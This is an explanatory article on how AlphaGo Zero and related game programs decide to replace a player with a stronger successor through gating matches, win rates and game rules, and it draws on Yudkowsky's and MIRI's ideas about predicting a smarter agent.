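# How game-playing AI accepts a stronger successor: gating matches, Elo ratings and the part played by the rules

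## Background: self-play, match results and the problem of judging a better player

A self-improving program produces a changed version of itself and then continues from that version. Each round requires a decision about whether the new version is better than the old one. This is hard to judge because a better version may do things that the old version could not have found and that its makers cannot explain. Programs for board games faced this problem early and overcame it. In 2017 DeepMind, an AI company in London, described a Go program called AlphaGo Zero in which a newly trained player had to beat the current one in a match before replacing it, so nobody had to understand why the new player won.

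Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares describe the general form of this difficulty in a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California. MIRI's *New report* (2015) gives the abstract. An agent that could predict in detail what a smarter successor would do would already be as smart as the successor. The agent must therefore reason about its successor in abstract terms, a constraint that Fallenstein and Soares call the Vingean principle. Much of the work they review concerns agents that prove theorems about their successors, though they think it unlikely that real systems would rely on proof alone. Yudkowsky's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations and could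 conclude from this that it was playing to win.

Reasoning of that kind can justify running a program, but it is much less useful for ranking two versions of the same program. An older and a newer AlphaGo Zero player share the same search procedure and training goal and differ only in the values of millions of network parameters, so almost anything one can infer from the design holds for both. A match can rank them without anyone having to predict either player's moves.

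Developers of self-improving coding agents, which rewrite their own source code, face the same choice. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) treat the choice of which modifications to carry forward as a central design question. They find that most existing systems run the modified agents on tasks and use the results to guide which ones continue, a pattern they call "evaluate-and-select" and try to avoid. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar loop, in which a system proposes a change, evaluates it, keeps it if it succeeds and starts the next round from there. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes how a successor changes from how reliably the selection process identifies an improvement. Board games are a good place to study that reliability because they provide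 about as clear a test as possible.

### Games with a fixed result

Go and chess are two-player zero-sum games of perfect information. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so if a win counts +1 and a loss −1, the two players' results add up to zero. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines a perfect-information game as one in which only one player moves at a time and each player knows the full current position and the complete history of moves. Texas Hold'em poker does not meet this definition because players hold private cards. The video game StarCraft fails both requirements because its players act simultaneously and see only part of the map.

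In chess, each side starts with sixteen pieces on a board of 64 squares and tries to trap the opposing king. In Go, the players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) puts the number of moves available in a typical position at around 35 in chess and around 250 in Go, and the number of possible positions at roughly 10^47 for chess and 10^170 for Go.

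In principle, every position in a finite game like checkers, chess or Go has a correct verdict. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo showed in 1913 that in such a game either one side can force a win or both sides can force at least a draw. Researchers have used computers to show that checkers, with about 10^18 positions, is a draw. Chess and Go have far too many positions to solve this way. Nobody can therefore grade a Go player by comparing its moves with perfect ones, and the practical alternative is to have it play against an opponent.

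The rules supply a verdict at the end of each game. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Each side's score is its stones plus its territory, and White gets a fixed compensation for moving second. The compensation normally includes half a point, which prevents a tie. Chess ends in checkmate or in one of several kinds of draw. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) records the outcome as −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. A short program can compute this number from the game record without any information about how either player chose its moves. Later sections call this kind of verdict ground truth.

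The scoring that human Go players use is not well defined if a game stops before the borders between territories are settled, and a beginner program can stop a game at almost any point. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues therefore trained the program with the Tromp-Taylor rules, a variant that can score any final position, and cut games off after 722 moves. They also let the program resign clearly lost training games to save computing time. When the program resigns, its own estimate decides the result instead of the rules, so they had it play 10% of the training games to the end and set the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations gave up a game it could have won.

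Arthur Samuel of IBM recognized in 1959 that such games were useful for studying machine learning. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, he listed what a problem needs for that purpose, including a definite goal and definite, known rules. He added that many economically important problems lack such rules.

### How an AlphaGo-type player chooses a move

A player of the AlphaGo type combines a neural network with a search. The network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, its parameters. In AlphaGo Zero its input is the arrangement of stones on the board, now and over the last few moves. Its output has two parts, which Silver and colleagues write as

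(p, v) = f(s)

where s is the position, p is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move, and v is a single number that estimates who will win. On the scale used in training, v runs from −1 (the player to move is certain to lose) to +1 (certain to win). The first AlphaGo, which Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, introduced, had separate networks for the two jobs. AlphaGo Zero uses one.

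The search is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), or tree search for short. It explores a tree of possible continuations. The network's two outputs limit the size of the tree, because p directs the search towards plausible moves and v makes it unnecessary to play every line to the end of the game. Each simulation starts from the current position and steps down the tree until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the search uses the value to update the average value of each move that led there. In training, AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 simulations for each move, which takes about 0.4 seconds.

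At each step down, the search takes the move with the largest sum Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions reached so far through that move. U is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly and the search has seldom tried:

U = c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c is a constant that sets how adventurous the search is. Suppose there are three sensible moves, c is 1, and the search has run 16 simulations:

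| Move | P | N | Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 11 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.3 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.40 | 0.20 | −0.20 |

The network initially favored A, and most of the early simulations went there, but they found a strong reply and A's average fell. The next simulation goes to B. As B collects visits its bonus shrinks, and if its average holds up it will end with the most visits of the three. In a match the program chooses the most visited move, so it plays B, whereas the network alone would have played A.

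A program's strength depends heavily on its search. Silver and colleagues also tested the network of their strongest AlphaGo Zero without search, playing its most probable move each time, and it rated slightly below the original 2015 program. A match tests the network and search together, so "player" here means a network with its search and a stated amount of computing per move.

### Self-play, candidates and incumbents

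Self-play is training in which a program learns from games against itself or its earlier versions. An early example is Samuel's checkers program, which could act as two players called Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its scoring formula as it played, while Beta kept the same formula for the whole game. If Alpha won a single game, Beta received Alpha's formula, which is a very lenient test for promotion. If Alpha lost, it got a black mark, and after about three of these the program drastically changed Alpha's formula, on the assumption that the formula had gone wrong.

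AlphaGo Zero's training starts from a network with random parameters, whose moves are accordingly random too. The program plays a game against itself and uses the search to choose every move for both sides. For each position it stores the probabilities that the search arrived at (π) and, once the game is over, the winner from the point of view of the player to move (z, either +1 or −1). Training then adjusts the parameters to reduce the quantity

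(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network's forecast v differs from the actual result. The second is large when its move probabilities p differ from those of the search. The third discourages extreme values of the parameters θ (its c is a different constant from the one in the search).

This can lift a program from random play because the search usually finds stronger moves than the network proposes. The network learns to propose at once what the search needed 1,600 simulations to find, and the next search starts from better proposals. Plaat adds that the opponent is always about as good as the learner, so the lessons automatically go from easy to hard. In its first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. Of the two targets the network learns to match, only z comes from the rules, while π comes from the player itself.

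The quantity above measures how well the network matches stored games. A network can improve on such a measure without playing better, or play better without improving on all of it, so finding out whether a new network is stronger requires having it play. When Silver and colleagues merged the two networks of the older design into one, the merged network became slightly less accurate at predicting professional players' moves and more accurate at predicting winners, and the player built on it was much stronger. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), DeepMind's account for the general public, describes every round of training as producing a stronger player, with the updated network rejoining the search to form a new version each time.

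The training program saves a copy of the network, called a *checkpoint*, at regular intervals. AlphaGo Zero saved one every 1,000 training steps. The player built on a new checkpoint is the *candidate*. The *incumbent* is the player currently accepted as best, and its games supply the training data. A *gating match* is a set of games between the two that decides whether the candidate replaces the incumbent. In AlphaGo Zero, the candidate had to win more than 55% of the games.

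That percentage is a *win rate*, the share of games that a player wins against a stated opponent under stated conditions, including the time per move, the hardware and who moves first. DeepMind's later program AlphaZero played a 100-game chess match at one minute per move against Stockfish, then among the strongest conventional chess programs. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Its win rate was 28%, but it scored 64% when each draw was counted as half a win, as is usual in chess. It won 25 of the 50 games in which it had the white pieces and so moved first, but only 3 of the 50 in which it had Black, which gives win rates of 50% and 6%.

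### The AlphaGo programs

DeepMind's programs came in quick succession, and their names are easy to mix up. Each program is dated by the match that made it known, except the last two, which are dated by publication.

- **AlphaGo Fan (October 2015)** beat the European champion Fan Hui, after training first on human experts' games and then by self-play.
- **AlphaGo Lee (March 2016)** beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, with larger networks and more training on its own games.
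- **AlphaGo Master (January 2017)** beat leading professionals online, using the learning method of AlphaGo Zero but starting from human games.
- **AlphaGo Zero (October 2017)** learned Go from the rules and self-play alone.
- **AlphaZero (December 2017)** applied a more general form of the method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, and dropped the gating match.

Plaat recounts that commentators on the 2016 match in Seoul found a few of AlphaGo's moves highly surprising. Ten years later, Hassabis (2026) singles out one of them, "Move 37", in *From games to biology and beyond*. The result of that game did not depend on anyone's opinion of the move.

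Whether a match can prove that a program on the list is better overall than the one before depends partly on how many games they played and how wide the margin was. It also depends on how the program does against other opponents, since it may beat its predecessor and still lose to someone else. In all of these comparisons, the rules of the game determined the winner without relying on either player's judgment, which leaves open how much of the achievement is due to the method of testing and how much to the game.

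## The gating match in AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero's training runs three processes at once. An optimiser keeps changing the network, an evaluator tests each changed version against the incumbent, and self-play workers use the incumbent to produce the games the optimiser learns from. Silver and colleagues give the details in the Methods section of their 2017 paper. Once started, a run continued without human intervention, so no person approved the replacements that took the program from random moves to superhuman play.

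### The three processes

In each training step, the optimiser draws 2,048 positions at random from the most recent 500,000 self-play games and adjusts all the network's parameters slightly to bring its outputs closer to the stored search probabilities and results. The learning rate, which sets the size of these adjustments, falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 over the course of training. The optimiser saves a new candidate every 1,000 steps.

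The self-play workers use only the incumbent, which plays 25,000 games against itself in each iteration. These games need variety as well as good moves, since a network trained on a single opening learns little about the others. For the first 30 moves of each game, the workers pick each move at random, in proportion to how often the search tried it. If the search tried three moves 960, 480 and 160 times, the workers play them with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. They also blend random noise, with a weight of one quarter, into the network's move probabilities for the current position, so that the search sometimes examines a move to which the network gave a low probability.

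The evaluator plays the candidate against the incumbent in 400 games. Because these games are meant to measure strength, both players always choose the move with the most visits instead of picking moves at random.

| | Self-play | Gating match |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Incumbent on both sides | Candidate against incumbent |
| Games | 25,000 per iteration | 400 per checkpoint |
| Simulations per move | 1,600 | 1,600 |
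| First 30 moves | Random, in proportion to visits | Most visited move |
| Later moves | Most visited move | Most visited move |
| Use of the results | Training data | Keep or replace the incumbent |

The candidate replaces the incumbent if it wins "by a margin of > 55%", in the paper's words. This is usually read as a win rate above 55%, which requires at least 221 wins in 400 games. Leela Zero, an open-source project that reproduced the method, also used 55% as a win rate. A literal margin of 55 percentage points would require more than 310 wins. A candidate that replaces the incumbent generates the training games and serves as the opponent for later candidates. Otherwise, the incumbent keeps both roles.

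### Why test at all, and why 55%

Silver and colleagues use the match to ensure that the best available player generates the training data. Both of the network's training targets come from the incumbent's games, so a weaker incumbent would supply worse move probabilities to imitate and results from worse play.

More training does not guarantee a stronger player at every checkpoint. Minigo, another open-source reimplementation, mostly ran without a gate, and its developers report in *Results*, their log of training runs, that strength varied a great deal between successive networks in one of their later runs. The variation seemed to grow as training continued. In AlphaGo Zero, promoting a weaker network would have affected training gradually, because one iteration's 25,000 games make up only 5% of the 500,000 from which the optimiser draws. The weaker network would have had to remain in place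 for some time before its games made up a large share of that data.

The threshold is above 50% to avoid "selecting on noise alone". A candidate exactly as strong as the incumbent would win more than half of the games in nearly half of all matches by luck. Requiring 55% makes promoting such a candidate much less likely, but also rejects some candidates that are slightly better. A later section calculates both error rates.

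Silver and colleagues do not derive the numbers 400 and 55%. Plaat remarks more generally that the paper's settings are public but the reasoning behind them is not always clear. Other values can work. In KataGo, a Go program that reached superhuman strength with far less computing than its predecessors, a candidate needs only 100 wins in 200 games (Wu, 2019, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*). An equally strong candidate passes that test slightly more often than not, so the threshold mainly screens out candidates that are clearly worse.

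Training continues from a candidate's parameters even if it fails its match. The optimiser runs continually, and the paper mentions no step that resets it to the incumbent's parameters after a failure. After another 1,000 training steps, it produces the next checkpoint for evaluation. The evaluator therefore affects what the network learns only by deciding which player generates the training data. This is a milder form of selection than discarding each rejected candidate and restarting from the incumbent.

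### What counts in the decision

The evaluator's decision depends only on how many of the 400 games the candidate wins. A win by half a point counts as much as a win by a large margin. The evaluator does not use the moves, any plans in the search trees, the players' forecasts of who was winning, or the values of the network's weights (parameters). The same evaluator could test any other program that played legal moves, however it worked internally.

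Silver and colleagues also used the evaluation games between successive players to calculate their published curve of playing strength over time. The replacement rule did not depend on this curve.

### How 400 games can differ

Because both players always choose the most visited move, a deterministic search would make them repeat the same game whenever they met with the same colours. A 400-game match with the colours divided equally would then consist of two different games, each played 200 times, and the candidate could score only 0, 200 or 400.

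AlphaGo Zero's search is not exactly repeatable. Before the network evaluates a new position, the program rotates or reflects the board in one of eight ways, chosen at random. All eight versions are equivalent under the rules of Go, and an ideal network would evaluate them identically, but a trained network's outputs differ somewhat between them. In an extreme case, the Minigo developers had a faulty run in which the network gave wildly different values to rotations of the same board. The differences are normally small, but they affect which branch the next simulation explores. If two moves finish a search with 801 and 799 visits, a different set of random choices could reverse their order, so that the program plays the other move and the game continues differently.

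Timing can have a similar effect. The program runs several simulations in parallel and sends positions to the network in groups of eight. A slight delay in one part of the machine can change the order in which results return, which in turn can change the averages that guide later simulations.

Silver and colleagues do not report how far the 400 games differed from one another, so it is unclear how much variety this produced in practice. They describe the added noise only as part of self-play and do not mention whether the evaluator used it. A program that stored the network's output for each position and reused it in later games would also lose the effect of the rotations, because it would get the same rotation every time that position came up. Variety matters for the threshold because 400 games that are mostly copies of a few would be much weaker evidence than 400 separate ones.

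Later programs deliberately vary their test games. In KataGo's, Wu keeps some randomness in move choice, though less than in self-play, and also varies the board size and some details of the rules. He switches off the added noise and other exploratory settings so that both players play close to their best. *QZero*, the Go program in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026), draws its moves at random from the network's probabilities even in evaluation games. Its evaluators continually update the win rates of earlier networks against the latest one. Drawing moves at random makes the games differ, but it also makes the tested player somewhat weaker than the network could support.

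### What changes from one player to the next

A candidate and the incumbent use the same search settings and differ only in their weights. The network in the three-day run has about 23 million weights, based on the layer sizes in the paper. The two players may be only a few thousand training steps apart.

Silver and colleagues chose everything else. They modelled the network on image-recognition systems, wrote the search, and set the error measure and the learning-rate schedule. Before the 40-day run, they roughly doubled the network's depth, added a table that lets the search recognise a position it has already reached by another order of moves, and re-tuned the search settings using the network from the three-day run as the test player. No candidate in either run could have made these changes, because a checkpoint contains only weights.

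The re-tuning also relied on match results, but with the network fixed and the search settings varied. *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes how DeepMind had done this for the earlier AlphaGo. DeepMind adjusted three to ten search settings, such as the constant that controls how adventurous the search is, and played each new combination against a baseline version. It chose which combination to try next by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to estimate how the win rate depends on the settings, with a margin of uncertainty, and proposes the combination with the largest expected improvement.

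Before the match with Lee Sedol, two rounds of this tuning raised the program's win rate against its untuned self from 50% to 63.2% and 64.4%. Either result would have easily passed AlphaGo Zero's gate, even though the network had not changed. The best settings were often far from those people had found by hand, and some worked only in combination, so adjusting one at a time would have missed them.

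In this case the results also led people to redesign the program. The older AlphaGo judged a position partly with its value network and partly with rollouts, quick games that a simpler player finishes from that position. During development, the tuning gave more and more weight to the value network, and Chen and colleagues report that this eventually led the team to abandon rollouts, which AlphaGo Zero does not use. The match results showed which mixture won more often, but the engineers made the decision to remove rollouts altogether, and AlphaGo Zero has no process that could make such a decision.

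### The cost of testing

The paper's totals allow a rough estimate of how much computation the gate added. The three-day run took 700,000 training steps, which gives about 700 checkpoints. Testing them all at 400 games each required about 280,000 games, compared with 4.9 million games of self-play. Both kinds of game use 1,600 simulations per move, so the gate added roughly 6% to the computation needed to generate games. The 40-day run took 3.1 million steps and 29 million self-play games, and the same calculation gives 1.24 million test games, or about 4%.

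KataGo used a similar share of its hardware for testing. For most of its 19-day run, it used 24 graphics processors for self-play, two for gating and one or two for training.

In the three-day run, a new checkpoint appeared about every six minutes. A game of 200 moves at 0.4 seconds per move lasts 80 seconds, so 400 games played one after another would take nearly nine hours. To keep up, the evaluator would have needed to play around 90 games at a time.

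Longer thinking times greatly increase the computation such tests need. When Chen and colleagues first tried to tune AlphaGo by checking settings one by one, they played 1,000 games per value at five seconds per move, which took 6.7 hours on 400 graphics processors. They later cut the number to 50 games per combination and used a statistical model that accounted for the extra noise. Leela Zero reduces the number of games by applying a statistical test during the match and stopping once the result is clear enough, often after a few dozen games, whereas DeepMind's evaluator plays all 400.

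The paper's figure of 25,000 self-play games per iteration does not fit easily with its other figures. The Minigo developers first took it to mean that each new network played 25,000 games. They then noticed that about 5 million games over 700 checkpoints is only about 7,000 each, and changed their own program to match. At 25,000 games per iteration, 4.9 million games make 196 iterations, so each iteration may have covered three or four checkpoints. This is possible because the three processes run independently. Alternatively, each accepted player may have produced about 25,000 games, in which case a little over a quarter of the candidates passed. Silver and colleagues do not give the number of promotions, so the totals are not enough to determine which reading is correct.

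### The matches against AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master

The gate compares only players from the same run, at 0.4 seconds per move. Silver and colleagues also tested the players produced by both runs against older programs, under the conditions of the 2016 match in Seoul, which gave each side two hours of thinking time followed by three extra periods of 60 seconds.

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero played 100 games against AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and won all of them. AlphaGo Zero ran on one machine with four TPUs, Google's specialised chips for neural networks, while AlphaGo Lee used 48 TPUs spread over many machines. The player from the 40-day run then beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11.

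The gating matches tested each player only against its predecessor, so they could not show whether a long series of players had also become stronger against other opponents. These results show that it had, because neither opponent had taken part in the gating matches. The improvement held with far more time per move.

The scores are weaker evidence for the gate itself. The paper reports no comparison run without a gate, so it does not show how much the testing contributed, and AlphaZero later succeeded without one. AlphaGo Zero also differed from AlphaGo Lee in more than its weights, and part of the 100–0 margin came from human engineering, including merging the two networks into one. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it used the same learning method. But it started from human games and still relied on rollouts and hand-designed descriptions of the position, so the 89–11 result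 does not isolate the effect of learning from self-play alone.

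## Accepting a player without understanding how it plays

The 89–11 score gave DeepMind good reason to believe that AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Master, but did not explain why. An engineer could accept the new program on that result without ever learning which moves had won the games.

To recognise a stronger player can mean at least four things:

- predicting which moves it will make
- explaining why those moves are good
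- judging correctly whether a particular move is good, with or without an explanation
- knowing that it will win, or how often

A person can have one of these abilities and lack the others. Anyone who can run a copy of AlphaGo Zero can predict nearly all its moves by seeing what the copy plays, without learning anything about Go. A spectator who follows a chess game with an engine running can see that a grandmaster has blundered, but may not know why the move was bad. Someone who has never learned the rules of Go can safely bet on AlphaGo Zero against AlphaGo Lee after hearing that it won all 100 of their games. The users of a gating match likewise learn only which player is likely to win.

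### Kasparov and the lesser grandmaster

In his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, considers a chess game between Garry Kasparov and "Mr. G", a grandmaster who is not in the running for world champion. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell from their moves which of them is stronger. To predict what either man will play, he can only look for the best move himself, so in any given position he would make the same guess for both.

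Yudkowsky still believes that Kasparov is the better player, so he predicts that Kasparov will beat Mr. G rather than draw or lose. The larger he thinks the difference in skill is, the more probability he puts on a win. A loss for Kasparov would be evidence against Yudkowsky's belief, even though he had predicted none of the moves.

In the essay's other example, a friend drives Yudkowsky to the airport through an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky cannot predict the turns, but he is confident of arriving. He needs to know only that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the streets.

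*Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains ideas in mathematics and AI alignment, names this state of mind after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. An observer of a sufficiently intelligent program becomes less confident about its exact actions and more confident about their outcome. When Vinge tried to write a story about a being of superhuman intelligence, his editor's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

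The uncertainty about actions follows from the Vingean principle that nobody can predict a smarter agent's moves in detail. A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* objects that a person could work through all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper. In principle they could, but they would be running Deep Blue very slowly, and the article's claim is about prediction without a machine's help. The claim does fail in very simple games such as noughts and crosses, where no player can be stronger than an adult who knows the best move in every position.

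Arbital extends the Kasparov example with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, an onlooker assigns a probability to every legal move. RandomBlue chooses its own moves at random, using those probabilities. The onlooker's forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both programs, yet she expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. Her belief about the result thus includes information that is missing from her beliefs about the moves. This is possible only because she cannot calculate every line of play to its end.

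A surprising move should also change her expectations in opposite directions depending on which program plays it. If Deep Blue plays a move she thought unlikely, she should lower her estimate of its opponent's chances, since the program has probably found a better move than the one she had in mind. If RandomBlue plays the same move, it has probably picked a bad one at random. She can draw either conclusion only if she already knows which program is playing.

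### The pinball objection

In a comment on *Belief in Intelligence*, a reader with the username Nominull objected that everybody knows a pinball will end up in the hole, even though nobody can easily calculate its path off all the bumpers, and asked, "Is gravity really such a genius?"

One of the replies describes a simplified machine made of tubes, with junctions at which a ball falls left or right. Someone who knows the probability of each turn can work out from those numbers alone that the ball will reach the bottom. The commenter argues that for Kasparov, a probability for every choice is not enough, and that one must also know he is trying to win. In principle, though, one could also calculate his results from the true probability of every move he would make in every position. The onlooker's probabilities are not enough because they mostly reflect her own ignorance, and RandomBlue shows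 how badly a player would do by choosing moves according to them.

Another reply is that water always flows downhill when it can, so a rule about each step is enough to predict that it will end up low. It never flows uphill first and then further down. But a chess player may give up a queen to force checkmate several moves later, and no similar rule about single moves would lead an onlooker to expect the win.

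A third commenter thinks there is nothing strange to explain. A thermostat set to 20°C will keep a room at 20°C, although nobody can say when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The result stays constant because the actions vary to suit the circumstances. An observer can detect such a system without knowing how it works by seeing that its results are consistent while its actions differ. The commenter adds that we know almost nothing about how Kasparov wins, but we can predict from his record that he will.

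That remark describes the gating match better than Yudkowsky's account. Yudkowsky predicts the result from what he knows of Kasparov's aims and ability. AlphaGo Zero's evaluator uses only the results of 400 games, and it would promote any player, even a pinball machine, that won more than 55% of them. MIRI studies how an agent could reason about its successor in the abstract, for cases where the agent must trust the successor's decisions before seeing their results. A Go program's developers can wait for the results, since a lost test game uses only computing time.

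### Strong play and human-like play

People who cannot judge a player by its results tend to judge it by whether it plays like an expert. An experiment by Silver and colleagues shows how this can go wrong. They trained a second network, with the same architecture as AlphaGo Zero's, to predict the moves in amateur games from KGS, an online Go server. They tested how well this network and the self-taught ones predicted the moves in a separate collection of professional games.

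| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-taught, three days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-taught, 40 days (larger network) | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The network trained on human games predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught player did, but the self-taught player beat the player built on that network within the first 24 hours of training. Ranking the two players by their resemblance to professionals would have put the losing player first.

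The last column gives the average squared error of the forecasts of who would win. A network that called every position even would score 0.25. The self-taught networks had lower errors, although they had learned from no human games. (The preprint's main text reverses this result in one sentence, but its table of errors gives the figures above.) Part of the difference may come from the training settings, because Silver and colleagues gave the winner forecast only a hundredth of its usual weight when they trained on human games. Even so, a network that is worse at guessing professionals' moves can still be better at judging which of them is winning.

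The self-taught networks chose the professional's move about half the time, and the stronger of the two did so slightly more often, so these figures do not show that strong play and human play are opposites. But the networks learned in a different order from people. Beginners learn in their first lessons about ladders, zigzag chases in which one player keeps threatening to capture a group of stones, sometimes right across the board. AlphaGo Zero understood ladders only much later in its training. A teacher who used them to check for basic competence could have failed a program that already played well in other respects.

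Its corner play developed just as unevenly. Professionals know many *joseki*, standard sequences of moves in the corners. About ten hours into the three-day run, AlphaGo Zero's favourite corner move was a weak one. At 47 hours it most often played an invasion that is also common among professionals, and later, as a far stronger player, it came to prefer a previously unknown variation. Both the weak move and the new variation would have surprised a professional. The rule that a strong player's surprising move is probably a good one could not have separated them, because it applies only to a player known to be strong, and AlphaGo Zero's strength was still to be established.

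Chess programs provide a more direct measure of how well an older version can predict a newer one. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) compared several versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, on positions from amateur games. The versions rated 1000, 1600, 2200 and 2700 on Leela's internal scale chose the same move as the 3200 version in 28%, 36%, 48% and 62% of positions, respectively. If each version's best guess at a stronger player's move is the move it would play itself, then each is in Yudkowsky's situation, and even the 2700 version would have guessed wrong in 38% of positions. These versions are much further apart than two successive AlphaGo Zero checkpoints, which presumably agree more often.

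The main purpose of that study was to build Maia, a set of networks that predict the moves of human players at a given level. The Maia network trained on players rated around 1900, who are good amateurs, chose the same move as the strongest Leela in 63% of positions, slightly more often than the 2700 Leela did. Being an earlier member of the same family gave the 2700 Leela no special ability to predict its successor's moves.

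Stockfish could also get stronger without playing much more like people. McIlroy-Young and colleagues limited how many moves ahead it could search, which is the usual way to weaken an engine. At depths of 11, 13 and 15, it matched human moves almost equally often, though its strength varied considerably. Stockfish matched human moves 33–41% of the time, the best version of Leela 46%, and Maia nearly 53%.

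More recently, *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) used one network architecture for both aims. The version trained on human games, Maia-3, predicts 57.1% of human moves on a different test set. Training the architecture on games that Leela had played against itself made Leela more than 100 Elo points stronger, and versions of Leela with the new architecture beat Stockfish in several computer tournaments. Monroe and colleagues conclude that strength and compatibility with people need not conflict. That seems right for the architecture, but they still had to train separate networks on different games. They also describe the behaviour of modern engines as "opaque even to experts".

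### Explanations that come afterwards

Strong human players could study AlphaGo Zero's games once it had won them. *Nature* published two commentaries with the paper, Singh's *A big step for AI* and one by Andy Okun and Andrew Jackson of the American Go Association. Okun and Jackson found that the program's openings and endgames had converged on human methods, but they called some of its middle-game judgements "truly mysterious". They had no doubt about who had won, but wrote that against AlphaGo Master the program seems to gain a little here and lose a little there, and "somehow ends up slightly ahead, as if by magic".

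Researchers can recover some of the missing explanation later. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a method for extracting new chess concepts from AlphaZero and presented four top grandmasters with positions that illustrated them. All four improved at solving such positions. AlphaZero had been accepted as a very strong player about six years earlier, based on its results. If its developers had insisted on understanding these concepts first, they would have had to wait for a method that did not yet exist. The study suggests that people can eventually learn AlphaZero's concepts, so a lack of understanding when a player is accepted may be only temporary.

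### When a weaker player grades the moves

If the incumbent inspects the candidate's moves one by one, it may be judging a player stronger than itself. A study of world chess champions faced the same difficulty. ChessBase's *Computers choose* describes how the chess program Crafty evaluated more than 37,000 positions to rank fourteen champions by the quality of their moves, although Crafty was arguably weaker than some of them. *Computers choose* defends the method on the grounds that the evaluations need only be accurate on average, since small occasional errors cancel out over so many positions.

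Random errors cancel out in this way, but errors in the same direction do not. *Chess Performance Benchmarking* points out that a player who avoids complications is likely to score better on such a measure than one who seeks difficult positions in order to win. It calls Crafty's supposed ability to rank players stronger than itself counterintuitive and in need of justification, and notes that the order of the champions changed with the depth of Crafty's search.

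An incumbent that graded its successor would have the same problem in a worse form. Wherever the two disagree, the incumbent rates its own move higher, so it would mark down the candidate's better moves along with its blunders. A candidate could get a perfect grade only by playing exactly as the incumbent does. Longer searches would help, as they do in training, but they would not remove the bias in positions that the incumbent misjudges however long it searches. A match avoids this because nobody has to grade the moves. If the incumbent is wrong about a move, the error counts against it in the result of the game.

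### The argument from results

The case for letting results take the place of understanding rests on four premises:

1. A player's strength shows in the results of its games.
2. Enough games measure those results reliably.
3. Successive wins over predecessors add up to overall progress.
4. The verdict on each game does not depend on either player's judgement.

If all four hold, developers can accept one replacement after another and reach a player far stronger than the first without understanding any of the changes. Much of computer chess already works like this. Monroe and colleagues report that the Stockfish project tests over 10,000 potential improvements a year on thousands of processor cores. A programmer may have a good reason for proposing a change, but it must still pass these tests to be accepted.

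In Go and chess, premise 1 is nearly a definition, since a strong player is one that wins. But winning may not be what one wants from the player. A gate like AlphaGo Zero's would reject Maia in favour of Leela, although Maia is the better model of a human opponent and might be the better teacher. Results also depend on match conditions, such as the time per move.

One objection to premise 2 is that the result could be luck, and 400 games may be too few to rule that out when two players are nearly equal. An objection to premise 3 is that players may beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so that a long run of victories brings no overall improvement.

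The other premises depend on premise 4. If Crafty's evaluation decided who had won each game, playing more games would measure that evaluation more precisely, and each successful candidate would be a player that scored higher on it than the last. In Go the rules decide who has won, and whether anything can do the same job elsewhere is a separate question.

### Who does the recognising

The incumbent plays to win all 400 games, loses more than 220 of them, and is replaced without ever evaluating the candidate's strength. Its evaluation of each lost game could favour itself until shortly before the end, and the score would be the same. Resignation is the one possible exception. If the evaluator allowed it, as self-play does, a player's low evaluation of its own position could end a game early, but only as a win for its opponent.

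The candidate does not detect its own superiority either, and the evaluator only counts wins. Only the people who set the threshold judged what the count means. They decided once, before seeing any candidate, that every candidate with more than 55% of the wins should take over.

A match against the incumbent is a good test of a candidate only if the two are fairly close in strength. AlphaGo Lee lost all 100 games to the three-day AlphaGo Zero and would presumably have lost nearly all of them to the 40-day version, so matches against it could hardly have shown which version was stronger. AlphaGo Zero's gate keeps the opponents close by making each successful candidate the opponent of the next. The drawback is that the players in the series are not all tested against the same opponent.

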